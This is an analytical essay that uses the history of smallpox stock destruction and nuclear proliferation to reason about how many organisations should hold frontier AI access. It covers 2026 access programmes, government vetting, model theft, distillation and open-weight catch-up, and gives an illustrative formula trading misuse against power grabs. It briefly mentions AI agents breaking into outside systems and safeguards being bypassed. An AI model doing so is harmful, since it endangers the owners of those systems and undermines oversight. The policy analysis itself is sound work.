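Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, after a vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO). *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign, concluded ten years later that only stored virus could credibly bring the disease back.

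The WHO began by finding out who had the smallpox virus. In 1975 it wrote to governments and to 823 virus laboratories, and it searched medical journals for anyone who had published work on smallpox. Seventy-four laboratories reported stocks, and one in China brought the total to 75. The true figure was a little higher, because several virologists declared in good faith that they had none and later found some. Most laboratories kept their samples to compare with suspicious specimens and hadn't thought of discarding them.

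Most directors therefore lost very little by giving up the virus. By July 1977, 57 of the 74 had agreed to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Eighteen laboratories held the virus at the end of that year, and 13 held it at the end of 1978.

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died, and the professor who ran the laboratory killed himself. One other person caught the disease and survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had most likely travelled through a service duct. Other experts disputed this, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, so it is still unclear how the virus got out.

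Most of the reduction had happened before the accident, but the accident changed the minds of directors who had kept the virus. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had it gave it up during 1979. That December, a WHO commission recommended that no more than four laboratories keep the virus, all subject to inspection.

South Africa was among the last to agree to give up its smallpox stocks. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the WHO history, its health authorities feared that a politically isolated country would struggle to diagnose a suspected case without its own samples. The British virologist Keith Dumbell then supplied cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which can't replicate and are safe to handle. These were enough for diagnosis, and South Africa destroyed its stocks in December 1983. After that, only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Moscow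 held stocks.

The two laboratories that kept smallpox stocks had been the WHO's reference laboratories during the eradication campaign and had the largest collections (Tucker 2009, *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*). Politics presumably favored them too, because with one stock in each superpower, neither had to trust the other with the only samples in the world.

A rough calculation suggests that cutting the number of laboratories holding smallpox greatly reduced the risk of an escape. The virus escaped from laboratories and caused outbreaks in London in 1973 and Birmingham in 1978. If about 75 laboratories held it until 1976 and far fewer afterwards, those two escapes happened over roughly 340 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.6% per laboratory per year. At that rate, 75 laboratories would have had around 19 escapes between 1984 and 2026, while two laboratories would have had a 60% chance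 of having none.

The 0.6% is probably too high, because the count begins in a year chosen because it had an accident. The two remaining laboratories are also surely safer than most of their predecessors, with filtered air, airlocks and full-body suits. But their clean record doesn't prove that they are safer, since two ordinary laboratories of the 1970s could easily have had the same record by luck.

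### Why nobody has destroyed the last two stocks

The WHO intended the last two holders to destroy their smallpox stocks too. In 1986 its experts first proposed a date for destroying the remaining virus, and member states have argued about it ever since at the World Health Assembly, which sets WHO policy.

| Year | Who decided or proposed it | Plan for the virus | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
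| 1986 | WHO expert committee | Destroy it in October 1987, if a further committee approves | The stocks remained |
| 1990 | WHO expert committee | Destroy it by the end of 1993 | Scientists protested, and DNA sequencing ran late |
| 1996 | World Health Assembly | Destroy it on 30 June 1999 | The Assembly authorised new research a month before the date |
| 1999 | World Health Assembly | End research in 2002 unless the Assembly renews it | The Assembly extended it with no end date |
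| 2006 | 46 African states, with a few others in support | Destroy it by 30 June 2010 | The United States, Russia and a few others blocked the proposal |
| 2011 | World Health Assembly | Destroy it, but on a date still to be agreed | The Assembly agreed no date |
| 2024 | World Health Assembly | Keep it for research | Next review due by 2029 |

Tucker calls the two sides retentionists and destructionists. Retentionists say the main danger comes from undeclared stocks, and that researchers need live virus to develop drugs and vaccines against an attack. Destructionists reply that every year of research carries some risk of an accident, or of a scientist smuggling out a sample. They also think a ban would carry more moral weight if no country were exempt.

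The research has been useful. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. By then, most of the committee overseeing the work saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond studies already approved, but most still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* reports that the 2024 decision to keep the virus was also meant to help with mpox, a related disease that has caused large outbreaks in recent years.

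These are decent reasons, but the people giving them aren't neutral. The Scientist reported that Inger Damon, who led smallpox research at the Atlanta laboratory, had written with two colleagues that more vaccine research was needed because synthetic biology could recreate the virus. She may well have been right, but researchers who have something rare to study can nearly always think of another experiment to do with it.

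The other member states also could do little if they lost patience. Tucker pointed out that if the Assembly voted for destruction, the United States and Russia could refuse to treat the vote as binding, or say they had complied and continue in secret. Once a limit leaves only a few powerful holders, it may be very hard to make them give up what they have.

### What the official count misses

Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to the United States in 1992. He told the CIA that the Soviet Union had developed smallpox as a weapon and stockpiled several tons of it, in breach of a treaty it had signed. If this is true, one of the two governments trusted with the virus held much more of it than the official count suggested. Alibekov also said that Vector, a Siberian laboratory, had worked on the weapon. In 1994 Russia moved its authorised stock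 from Moscow to Vector without asking the WHO first.

The WHO could not have caught this by counting samples. Tucker explains that it had no power to check what governments told it, and the reduction in stocks depended on good faith. Virus stocks are also hard to count because scientists grow more virus whenever they work with it, and a small frozen vial is easy to hide. In 2008 Vector announced that it had thrown away 200 samples that no longer grew, reducing its collection from 891 to 691, with no WHO inspector watching. The WHO inspects both sites regularly, most recently Vector in November 2025 and Atlanta in spring 2026, according to its *Biosafety inspection reports*. Inspectors can judge whether a laboratory is safe, but they can't rule out that someone removed a vial twenty years ago.

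Some holders didn't know they had smallpox. Forgotten samples turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. In 2014, workers found 16 old vials in a facility belonging to the National Institutes of Health, the main medical research agency in the United States, and six of them contained virus that could still grow. Other finds probably went unrecorded. In Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, the virologist Peter Jahrling suggested that people who came across such vials in the past would probably have sterilised them.

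Synthetic biology has since made the number of official smallpox holders less meaningful. WHO rules forbid any other laboratory to hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA, but Tucker noted that the organisation couldn't enforce this. In 2015 a group of WHO advisers concluded that the new techniques had increased the risk of smallpox returning. The following year, the committee overseeing smallpox research learned that scientists had made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA, and the scientists published their work in 2018. Two laboratories still have permission to keep smallpox, but a larger, unknown number could make it, and destroying both stocks would not change that number.

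For the first few years, limiting the number of holders probably removed most of the danger of an accident. It gave much less protection against a government willing to lie, and it has become less effective against deliberate misuse as more people have become able to make the smallpox virus.

### The nuclear crowd that never came

In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By the end of the 1970s there were between six and eight, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device, and South Africa, which was building its first. Today there are nine: the original four plus China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa has since given up its weapons.

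Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to choose an alarming number. But Moeed Yusuf's 2009 Brookings Institution review of decades of forecasts found that experts had also consistently expected the weapons to spread faster than they did. One common mistake was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one. Sweden dropped a serious programme, South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure, and many American allies decided they could rely on American weapons instead.

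The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also helped, though it is hard to say how much. It recognises five nuclear powers, and all the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Such a treaty works best on countries that were already partly willing to forgo the weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

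Nuclear weapons also have a physical bottleneck, because enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and spy satellites have some chance of finding. Even so, South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before its president publicly disclosed the program in 1993.

Some forecasts may have been wrong partly because governments believed them. If officials expected 25 nuclear powers and worked harder to prevent that, the low number is a success for the policy and not evidence that the danger was imaginary. This explanation can't be tested directly, because we can't observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty.

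### Waltz and Sagan on whether more is better

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might make the world safer, provided the weapons spread slowly.

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons deter war because of the losses an attacker could suffer. A government attacking a country that has only conventional weapons can hope to win with few losses. If the victim has nuclear weapons, the attacker could lose its largest cities, which no gain would justify. Even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A small arsenal will also do, because if a country has twenty warheads and moves them around, no attacker can be confident of destroying all of them. Waltz didn't think rulers had to be wise or kind for this to work, only that they had to want to survive, which even brutal rulers usually do.

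Waltz was still making the case in 2012, when he argued that Israel's nuclear monopoly in the Middle East was destabilizing and that an Iranian bomb would restore the balance. His argument resembles the one for having several AI companies able to resist a power grab, since in both the greatest danger is one side having something nobody else can match.

Scott Sagan, who also warned about extra guards at nuclear sites, replied that governments don't make these decisions as a single sensible person would, because much of the work is done by armed forces with their own routines and interests. He argued that deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival that is still building its first bombs, each side's weapons can survive an attack, and nobody uses a weapon by accident or without permission. He thought armed forces could fail to meet each of these conditions. Officers tend to think war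 is likely sooner or later, which makes an early attack look attractive. They may also neglect dull protective measures and cover up mistakes that others could have learned from.

The best evidence for Sagan's view comes from the United States, which had more money and experience than any newcomer would. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

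Nobody involved wanted a war, every part of the system was there for a good reason, and the rational ruler in Waltz's argument played no part. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse, because many would build their weapons in secret, have little money for safety devices, and perhaps have neighbours only minutes away by missile. Waltz answered that a country with a dozen warheads can watch them more easily than a superpower can watch thousands.

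Sagan and Waltz drew different lessons from India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought each other in the mountains around Kargil a year later. Sagan concluded that nuclear weapons hadn't prevented a war, and might even have encouraged Pakistan to start it. Waltz emphasised that the fighting stayed small. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile without a warhead into Pakistan, an organisational failure much like those Sagan had predicted. It killed nobody, and Pakistan's leaders didn't retaliate, as Waltz would have hoped.

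Sagan's argument about accidents seems stronger than Waltz's, since Waltz gives little reason to think that fear of retaliation makes wiring more reliable. It is much harder to judge from examples whether deterrence prevents more deaths than accidents might cause.

### What the statistics can tell

Robert Rauchhaus (2009) tried to settle the question with data on pairs of countries in each year from 1885 to 2000. He compared pairs in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, controlling for other influences on war, such as distance and alliances. War appeared far less likely when both countries had nuclear weapons, and more likely when only one did. This would support Waltz's view for rivals that both have nuclear weapons, and Sagan's for the period when only one has them.

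Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), using methods better suited to rare events. They found that two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight a war. Pairs with one nuclear power had more low-level conflict, but not more wars. Earlier estimates had implied that two nuclear powers were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which is an implausibly large effect. There have been few such pairs, and when almost none of them fight, a standard statistical method can produce an enormous effect from very little evidence.

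"Not significantly less likely" means that the data can't distinguish a real effect from chance, so deterrence may still work. Nine nuclear powers make only 36 pairs, and most, such as Britain and Israel, have no obvious reason to fight. Kennedy's 25 would have made 300. Statistics on the existing pairs are weak evidence about a world with that many, in which the new nuclear powers would have been different countries with different quarrels.

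### What carries over to AI

The smallpox record supports having fewer holders when the danger is an accident and most holders have little use for what they hold. It also suggests that reluctant holders can be persuaded by offering them a safer substitute. South Africa gave up the virus when it got one, and an organisation that wants a frontier model only to repair its own software might similarly accept a narrower tool.

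Smallpox was easy to give up because hardly anyone could make money from it. A laboratory director who gave up the lab's stock in 1976 lost a few vials from the back of a freezer. An AI company that gave up its best model would lose its main product, and its customers would lose something they use every day. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because governments valued them highly, but no government was selling warheads to millions of customers.

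Model weights are also easier to copy than smallpox virus or nuclear warheads. Someone who wants more virus has to grow it, keep it cold and carry it, and someone who wants another warhead has to find more uranium or plutonium. The Vector samples were hard to track even though each one could be in only one place at a time. A thief can send a copy of a model's weights across the world and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

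The logic of nuclear deterrence applies only partly to frontier AI. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked, which is fairly easy with a missile and often difficult with a cyberattack. It also protects mainly the country that has the weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, although it never had full control of them, and the other nuclear powers did not go to war for it when Russia invaded. A company with a frontier model might likewise defend itself against a rival without protecting anybody else.

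Neither case provides much evidence about the risk of power grabs within a country. A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials, and neither smallpox nor nuclear weapons can do their work. A nuclear arsenal may protect him from invasion, but it doesn't stop his own guards from arresting him. Advanced AI might replace all these people, so the fact that nuclear powers never used the bomb to take over their own governments is little reason to expect the same restraint with AI.

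Two cases are very few, and we can't compare them with what would have happened if 75 laboratories had kept smallpox into the 2020s or 25 countries had had the bomb by 1975. The fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk had been 1% in each of those 81 years, there would still have been a 44% chance of getting through them all.

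## How many hold frontier AI access today, and can the number be controlled?

Nobody keeps a public register of who can use the most capable AI models, so a count for December 2026 has to rely on company announcements, programme rules and press reports. With smallpox, by contrast, the WHO could write to 823 laboratories and ask whether they held the virus.

### The developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest publicly available models. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most restricted model, lists scores on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, of 69.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's model leads on a test of business tasks. Anthropic chose the tests and had no reason to favor its rivals, so the real gaps are probably no larger than these scores suggest.

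Quartz (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was closing in on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had beaten both on at least one independent test. There are therefore three or four developers at the frontier, depending on whether a developer a few months behind counts.

Far more people are close to the dangerous capabilities than this suggests. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, but it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Some of Anthropic's restricted models have also been outperformed by its less restricted ones. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of organisations. Opus 5.5 was also better at rediscovering known software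 flaws and at designing proteins.

If someone published a reliable way to bypass Fable 5.2's safeguards, the number of holders could rise from hundreds to millions even if no new organisation joined a programme.

### What vetted organisations may do

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Demand for access was much greater than supply. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying for it.

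A government order of 12 June then led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, from everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later restored access for roughly 100 approved organisations, Quartz reported, so a government official determined how many held that model.

In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members into the highest level.

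| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
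| Approved users in each organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The rules cap the number of users inside an organisation but not the number of organisations. If 200 organisations each filled all 25 places at the highest level, 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data, and it can withdraw access at any time.

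Applicants for access must prove who they are and provide evidence of their work, but they only have to attest that they have the required security controls, such as background checks for the two higher levels. The WHO relied on similar declarations about smallpox, with mixed results. Unlike the WHO, Anthropic can monitor much of what its users do. It normally keeps their Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some organisations are exempt.

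OpenAI moved to wider access earlier. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in April the company was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic's position is closer to OpenAI's than its smaller programme suggests. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools.

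OpenAI's Daybreak programme works through security companies and consultancies. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, August 2026) names 16 partners, including IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare. They can use Daybreak Blue for a broad range of defensive work, or Daybreak Red for more closely governed work such as test attacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* gives examples from 16 companies, five of which were on the August list. Together the two documents name 27 companies, but OpenAI gives no total.

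Neither company lets its partners pass on access to the model. A Daybreak partner can search a hospital's network for flaws and deliver the results, but the hospital can't give the model instructions. Anthropic has similar rules for firms that serve customers because, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch has much less scope for misuse. The hospital benefits from the capability without becoming a holder, but it has no access of its own if the partner withdraws.

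Together, the two developers' programmes probably cover several hundred organisations and at least several thousand people. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks work with both developers, so adding up the membership lists would count them twice. Each is only one possible source of misuse, but is harder to cut off than a company with a single supplier.

### Does the White House choose the holders?

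On 17 July 2026, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a new programme called Gold Eagle, the companies would need government approval before bringing partners into a launch. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases and that any cooperation with it is voluntary. Quartz attributes CNBC's account to one person familiar with the matter, while *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) mentions two.

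CNBC's sources seem to have been wrong about Gold Eagle, or at least to have combined two policies. The White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies report flaws that AI has found, and officials help to check them and decide which to fix first. The description doesn't mention approving users. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the programme implements one part of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, while a separate part covers early government access to new models. Joining Gold Eagle therefore doesn't make a company a holder.

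The executive order also supports the official's claim that cooperation is voluntary. A clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* bars reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

But CNBC's sources were probably right that the government had a lot of influence. OpenAI had restricted its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted, after officials pressed it to delay the launch. Anthropic had just lost the use of two models under mandatory export controls. A company in that position may treat an official request as an instruction, whatever the executive order permits.

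The arrangements have since become more formal but not much clearer. In early August, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, so outsiders couldn't see which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that it was still unpublished. The headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that companies found the selection of partners confusing.

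The government also wants access for itself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the National Security Agency, the US electronic espionage agency, had a key role in the testing programme.

The best evidence of current practice is Anthropic's October rules, which say that the company reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. The rules mention no such review for the two lower levels, and OpenAI didn't mention government approval when it announced its Daybreak partners in August. So the government helps choose at least some of the users with the most powerful access, but the companies haven't said whether it can veto an applicant they want to accept.

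Government vetting could reduce misuse, because intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. The secrecy is harder to defend, because an unpublished list drawn up with the executive branch is a poor safeguard against a power grab by a head of government. Officials could leave out organisations likely to oppose them, and few people would notice.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

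The access programmes cover models that the developers are willing to let some outsiders use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also have internal-only models far more powerful than anything they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff disagree about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

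Anonymous sources can't establish how many employees hold each view, but there is public evidence that the internal models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic is right, though its point also suits a company that makes money by releasing models. In some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the agents were running on unreleased models. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but someone may still steal it and employees may still misuse it.

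It also leaves the developer with a capability that very few others can match. Anthropic and OpenAI may roughly balance each other, but courts, legislatures and software maintainers would have only weaker models. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get products built on them. This would spread many of the benefits, much as Daybreak partners deliver results to their customers. But it would do little for anyone who had to oppose the companies, because the companies could withdraw the products.

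### How others get the capability anyway

A developer can limit the number of organisations it admits, but others can gain the same capability without its permission.

Anyone who steals the weights becomes a holder the developer can't cut off, and guarding against theft takes time. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security, but companies in a race are tempted to skip such delays.

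**Leaks through partners** are more likely but easier to stop. An employee might lend an account to a friend, or an intruder might steal an API key, a code that lets a program use the model. Anthropic already makes organisations replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen one soon stops working, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even for Defense Access. If an organisation in the two higher levels exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces on Anthropic's own platform lose the special access until it is back within the limit. These measures work against outsiders but would do much less to stop an approved tester from misusing the model during normal work.

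**Copying from outputs**, also called distillation, means asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca for less than $600. Later research found that such imitations had copied the original's style more than its abilities. But the method can transfer skill when the examples include good step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its own R1 model to make much smaller models considerably better at mathematics. A developer can make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. A product that returns only patches gives a copier even less to train on.

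**Independent development** is the hardest to prevent because it requires no contact with the original model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities by 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Even perfect security at Anthropic would not have prevented a second developer from having the capability within a month.

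OpenAI kept control of its model, so the number of unrestricted users stayed limited. That limit disappears once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model.

### How long does a restriction last?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

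Both figures can be right, because an open model can be further behind the best closed model at one task than at another. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in June, 60 in September and 70 in December on both a general test and a cybersecurity test. An open model released in December that scores 60 on the general test and 50 on the cybersecurity test is three months behind on the first and six months behind on the second. Developers of open models may also concentrate on the skills that well-known general tests measure, which would make their models look closer to the best closed models than they are at specialised work.

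Raschka's estimate also came about seven weeks after Epoch AI's, and a single release by either side can change the gap by months. Estimates made on the same day can still differ if one compares open models only with products on public sale and the other includes restricted models. Counting internal-only models would make either gap longer.

Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to deciding who may use a cyber model. If it applied exactly to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have caught up between early October and early November 2026. Raschka's figure would put the date in early July. Either way, Project Glasswing's first members had a head start of months over attackers who relied on downloadable models.

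A three-month gap is an average over many skills, so the gap in any one skill could be smaller or larger. An open model that is weak at most things could still be very good at writing exploits, and its other weaknesses wouldn't matter to an attacker who wanted it for that.

### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should try to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare this to stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting dangerous help. Rival states could cooperate on this because none of them wants terrorists to have these capabilities.

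Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). When a capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to develop it, but the cost then falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. If the cost fell by two-thirds a year, for example, a model that took $300 million to train would take about $11 million three years later. A government trying to stop the capability from spreading would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, held by more and more owners. Toner thinks this would become impractical and authoritarian. She prefers to treat the period before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", during which society should prepare for everyone to have it.

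The disagreement is partly about whether controlling chips can limit access to AI as controlling enriched uranium and plutonium limited access to nuclear weapons. Making a bomb still takes a large plant, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, so control over chips gets weaker with time. It still helps, because someone with a few chips can't run thousands of copies of a model at once. Chip controls may therefore limit the scale of an attack for longer than they limit who can attempt one.

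In cybersecurity, the events of 2026 fit Toner's view better. A competitor matched Mythos Preview within a month, and open models were likely to catch up in well under a year. But a buffer helps only if defenders use it, and Glasswing's backlog of unchecked and unrepaired flaws suggests a longer restriction would have been useful.

The case for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's approach is stronger for biological weapons. A buffer of six or seven months is too short even for a vaccine developed as fast as the first Covid-19 ones, and better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment would take years to put in place. Toner would presumably reply that work on these defences should start now, which is good advice, but until they exist, each extra year of restriction is worth much more than it is for software.

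## Can the best number of holders be calculated?

Aircraft makers can calculate how many engines an airliner should have. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. Scott Sagan used this example in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his explanation that Boeing made this calculation for the 777 and found that two engines would be safer than three or more.

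In his illustration, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures also destroy all the other engines. If each engine fails on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the chance of losing all power is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three.

Boeing could do this because it knew how reliable modern engines were. Sagan adds that in more complex organisations it is often hard to know when to stop adding safeguards, because nobody can predict the chances of very rare events. Adding a holder of frontier AI access involves the same trade-off as adding an engine, since each new holder might stop a power grab but might also cause a disaster, and nobody knows the failure rates for holders.

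### A model with both dangers

A formula can still show what the answer depends on. The one below and its inputs are invented for illustration, and no published study supports them.

Over some fixed period, each holder has a chance $m$ of misusing the capability (including by accident, or by losing it to a thief) and a chance $g$ of attempting a power grab. Each of the other holders has an independent chance $b$ of stopping an attempt. A successful power grab is $H$ times as bad as a serious misuse. With $n$ holders, the expected loss is

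$$L(n) = 1 - (1-m)^n + H\left[1 - \left(1 - g(1-b)^{n-1}\right)^n\right].$$

The part before $H$ is the chance that at least one holder misuses the capability. Inside the square brackets, $(1-b)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the other holders fail to stop an attempt, so $g(1-b)^{n-1}$ is the chance that a particular holder tries to seize power and succeeds. The rest of the bracket turns this into the chance that at least one of the $n$ holders succeeds. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the harm from one serious misuse, with $g$ at 5% throughout.

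| Number of holders | $m$ = 0.5%, $b$ = 50%, $H$ = 1 | $m$ = 1%, $b$ = 50%, $H$ = 1 | $m$ = 1%, $b$ = 80%, $H$ = 1 | $m$ = 1%, $b$ = 50%, $H$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 51.4 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 28.7 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Best number | 6 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

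The model gives a best number of holders, but that number falls from six to one when the chance of misuse rises by half a percentage point. It becomes three if the other holders are better at stopping power grabs, and nine if a power grab is ten times as bad as a misuse. Nobody has measured any of these inputs for frontier AI, and a careful person could defend any of the four columns.

Two holders are worse than one in all three columns where $b$ is 50%. At that value, a second holder barely changes the risk of a power grab but nearly doubles the risk of misuse.

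When all the chances are small, the loss is roughly

$$n\left[m + Hg(1-b)^{n-1}\right],$$

and the best number depends only on $b$ and on how large $Hg$ is compared with $m$. This makes the inputs less odd than they look. It may seem strange that a holder is five times as likely to attempt a power grab as to misuse the capability. But if the chance of an attempt is only 0.05% and a power grab is a thousand times as bad as a misuse, $Hg$ is the same as in the last column and nine holders are still best. The length of the period doesn't matter much either, as long as both chances grow with it in the same proportion.

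If $b$ is 50%, one holder is best until $Hg$ is about six times $m$. Near that point, a tiny change in an input can greatly change the best number of holders. With $g$ at 5% and $H$ at 1, five holders are best if $m$ is 0.88%, and one is best if $m$ is 0.89%. At these values, one and five holders are almost equally good, so picking the wrong number does little harm if the inputs are right, but a great deal if $H$ turns out to be 10.

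The best number of holders rises more slowly at higher stakes. Starting from the last column, raising $H$ from 10 to 100 increases the best number from nine to 13, and raising $H$ to 1,000 increases it to 17. Each additional holder halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a few more holders can offset a very large increase in the stakes. Someone who thinks hundreds of organisations should hold a capability in order to prevent a power grab must therefore think that most of them would be weak or dependent on one another, or that the capability has large benefits that the formula leaves out.

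If holders are weak, with $b$ at only 10%, and the other inputs are those of the last column, the expected loss is 51.0% of a misuse with one holder, 187% with ten and 51.3% with sixty. The best choices are therefore one holder or many, and a compromise such as ten is more than three times as bad as either.

Someone who can't choose between the columns can average them. If all four are equally likely, seven holders are best, with an average loss of 7.6%, compared with 17.1% for one holder. Seven isn't the best number in any single column, but it has the lowest average loss because the losses in the last column are so large that avoiding them matters most. The average depends on how much weight each set of inputs deserves, which is as hard to measure as the inputs themselves.

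### Holders that don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that holders act independently. But a single cause, such as a government order, could disable all the other holders at once, and any attempt would then succeed. With the inputs that made nine holders best, a 5% chance of such an event lowers the best number to seven, and a 20% chance lowers it to one. Collusion between a few projects, which *AI centralization and the One Ring* also raises as a concern, would have a similar effect.

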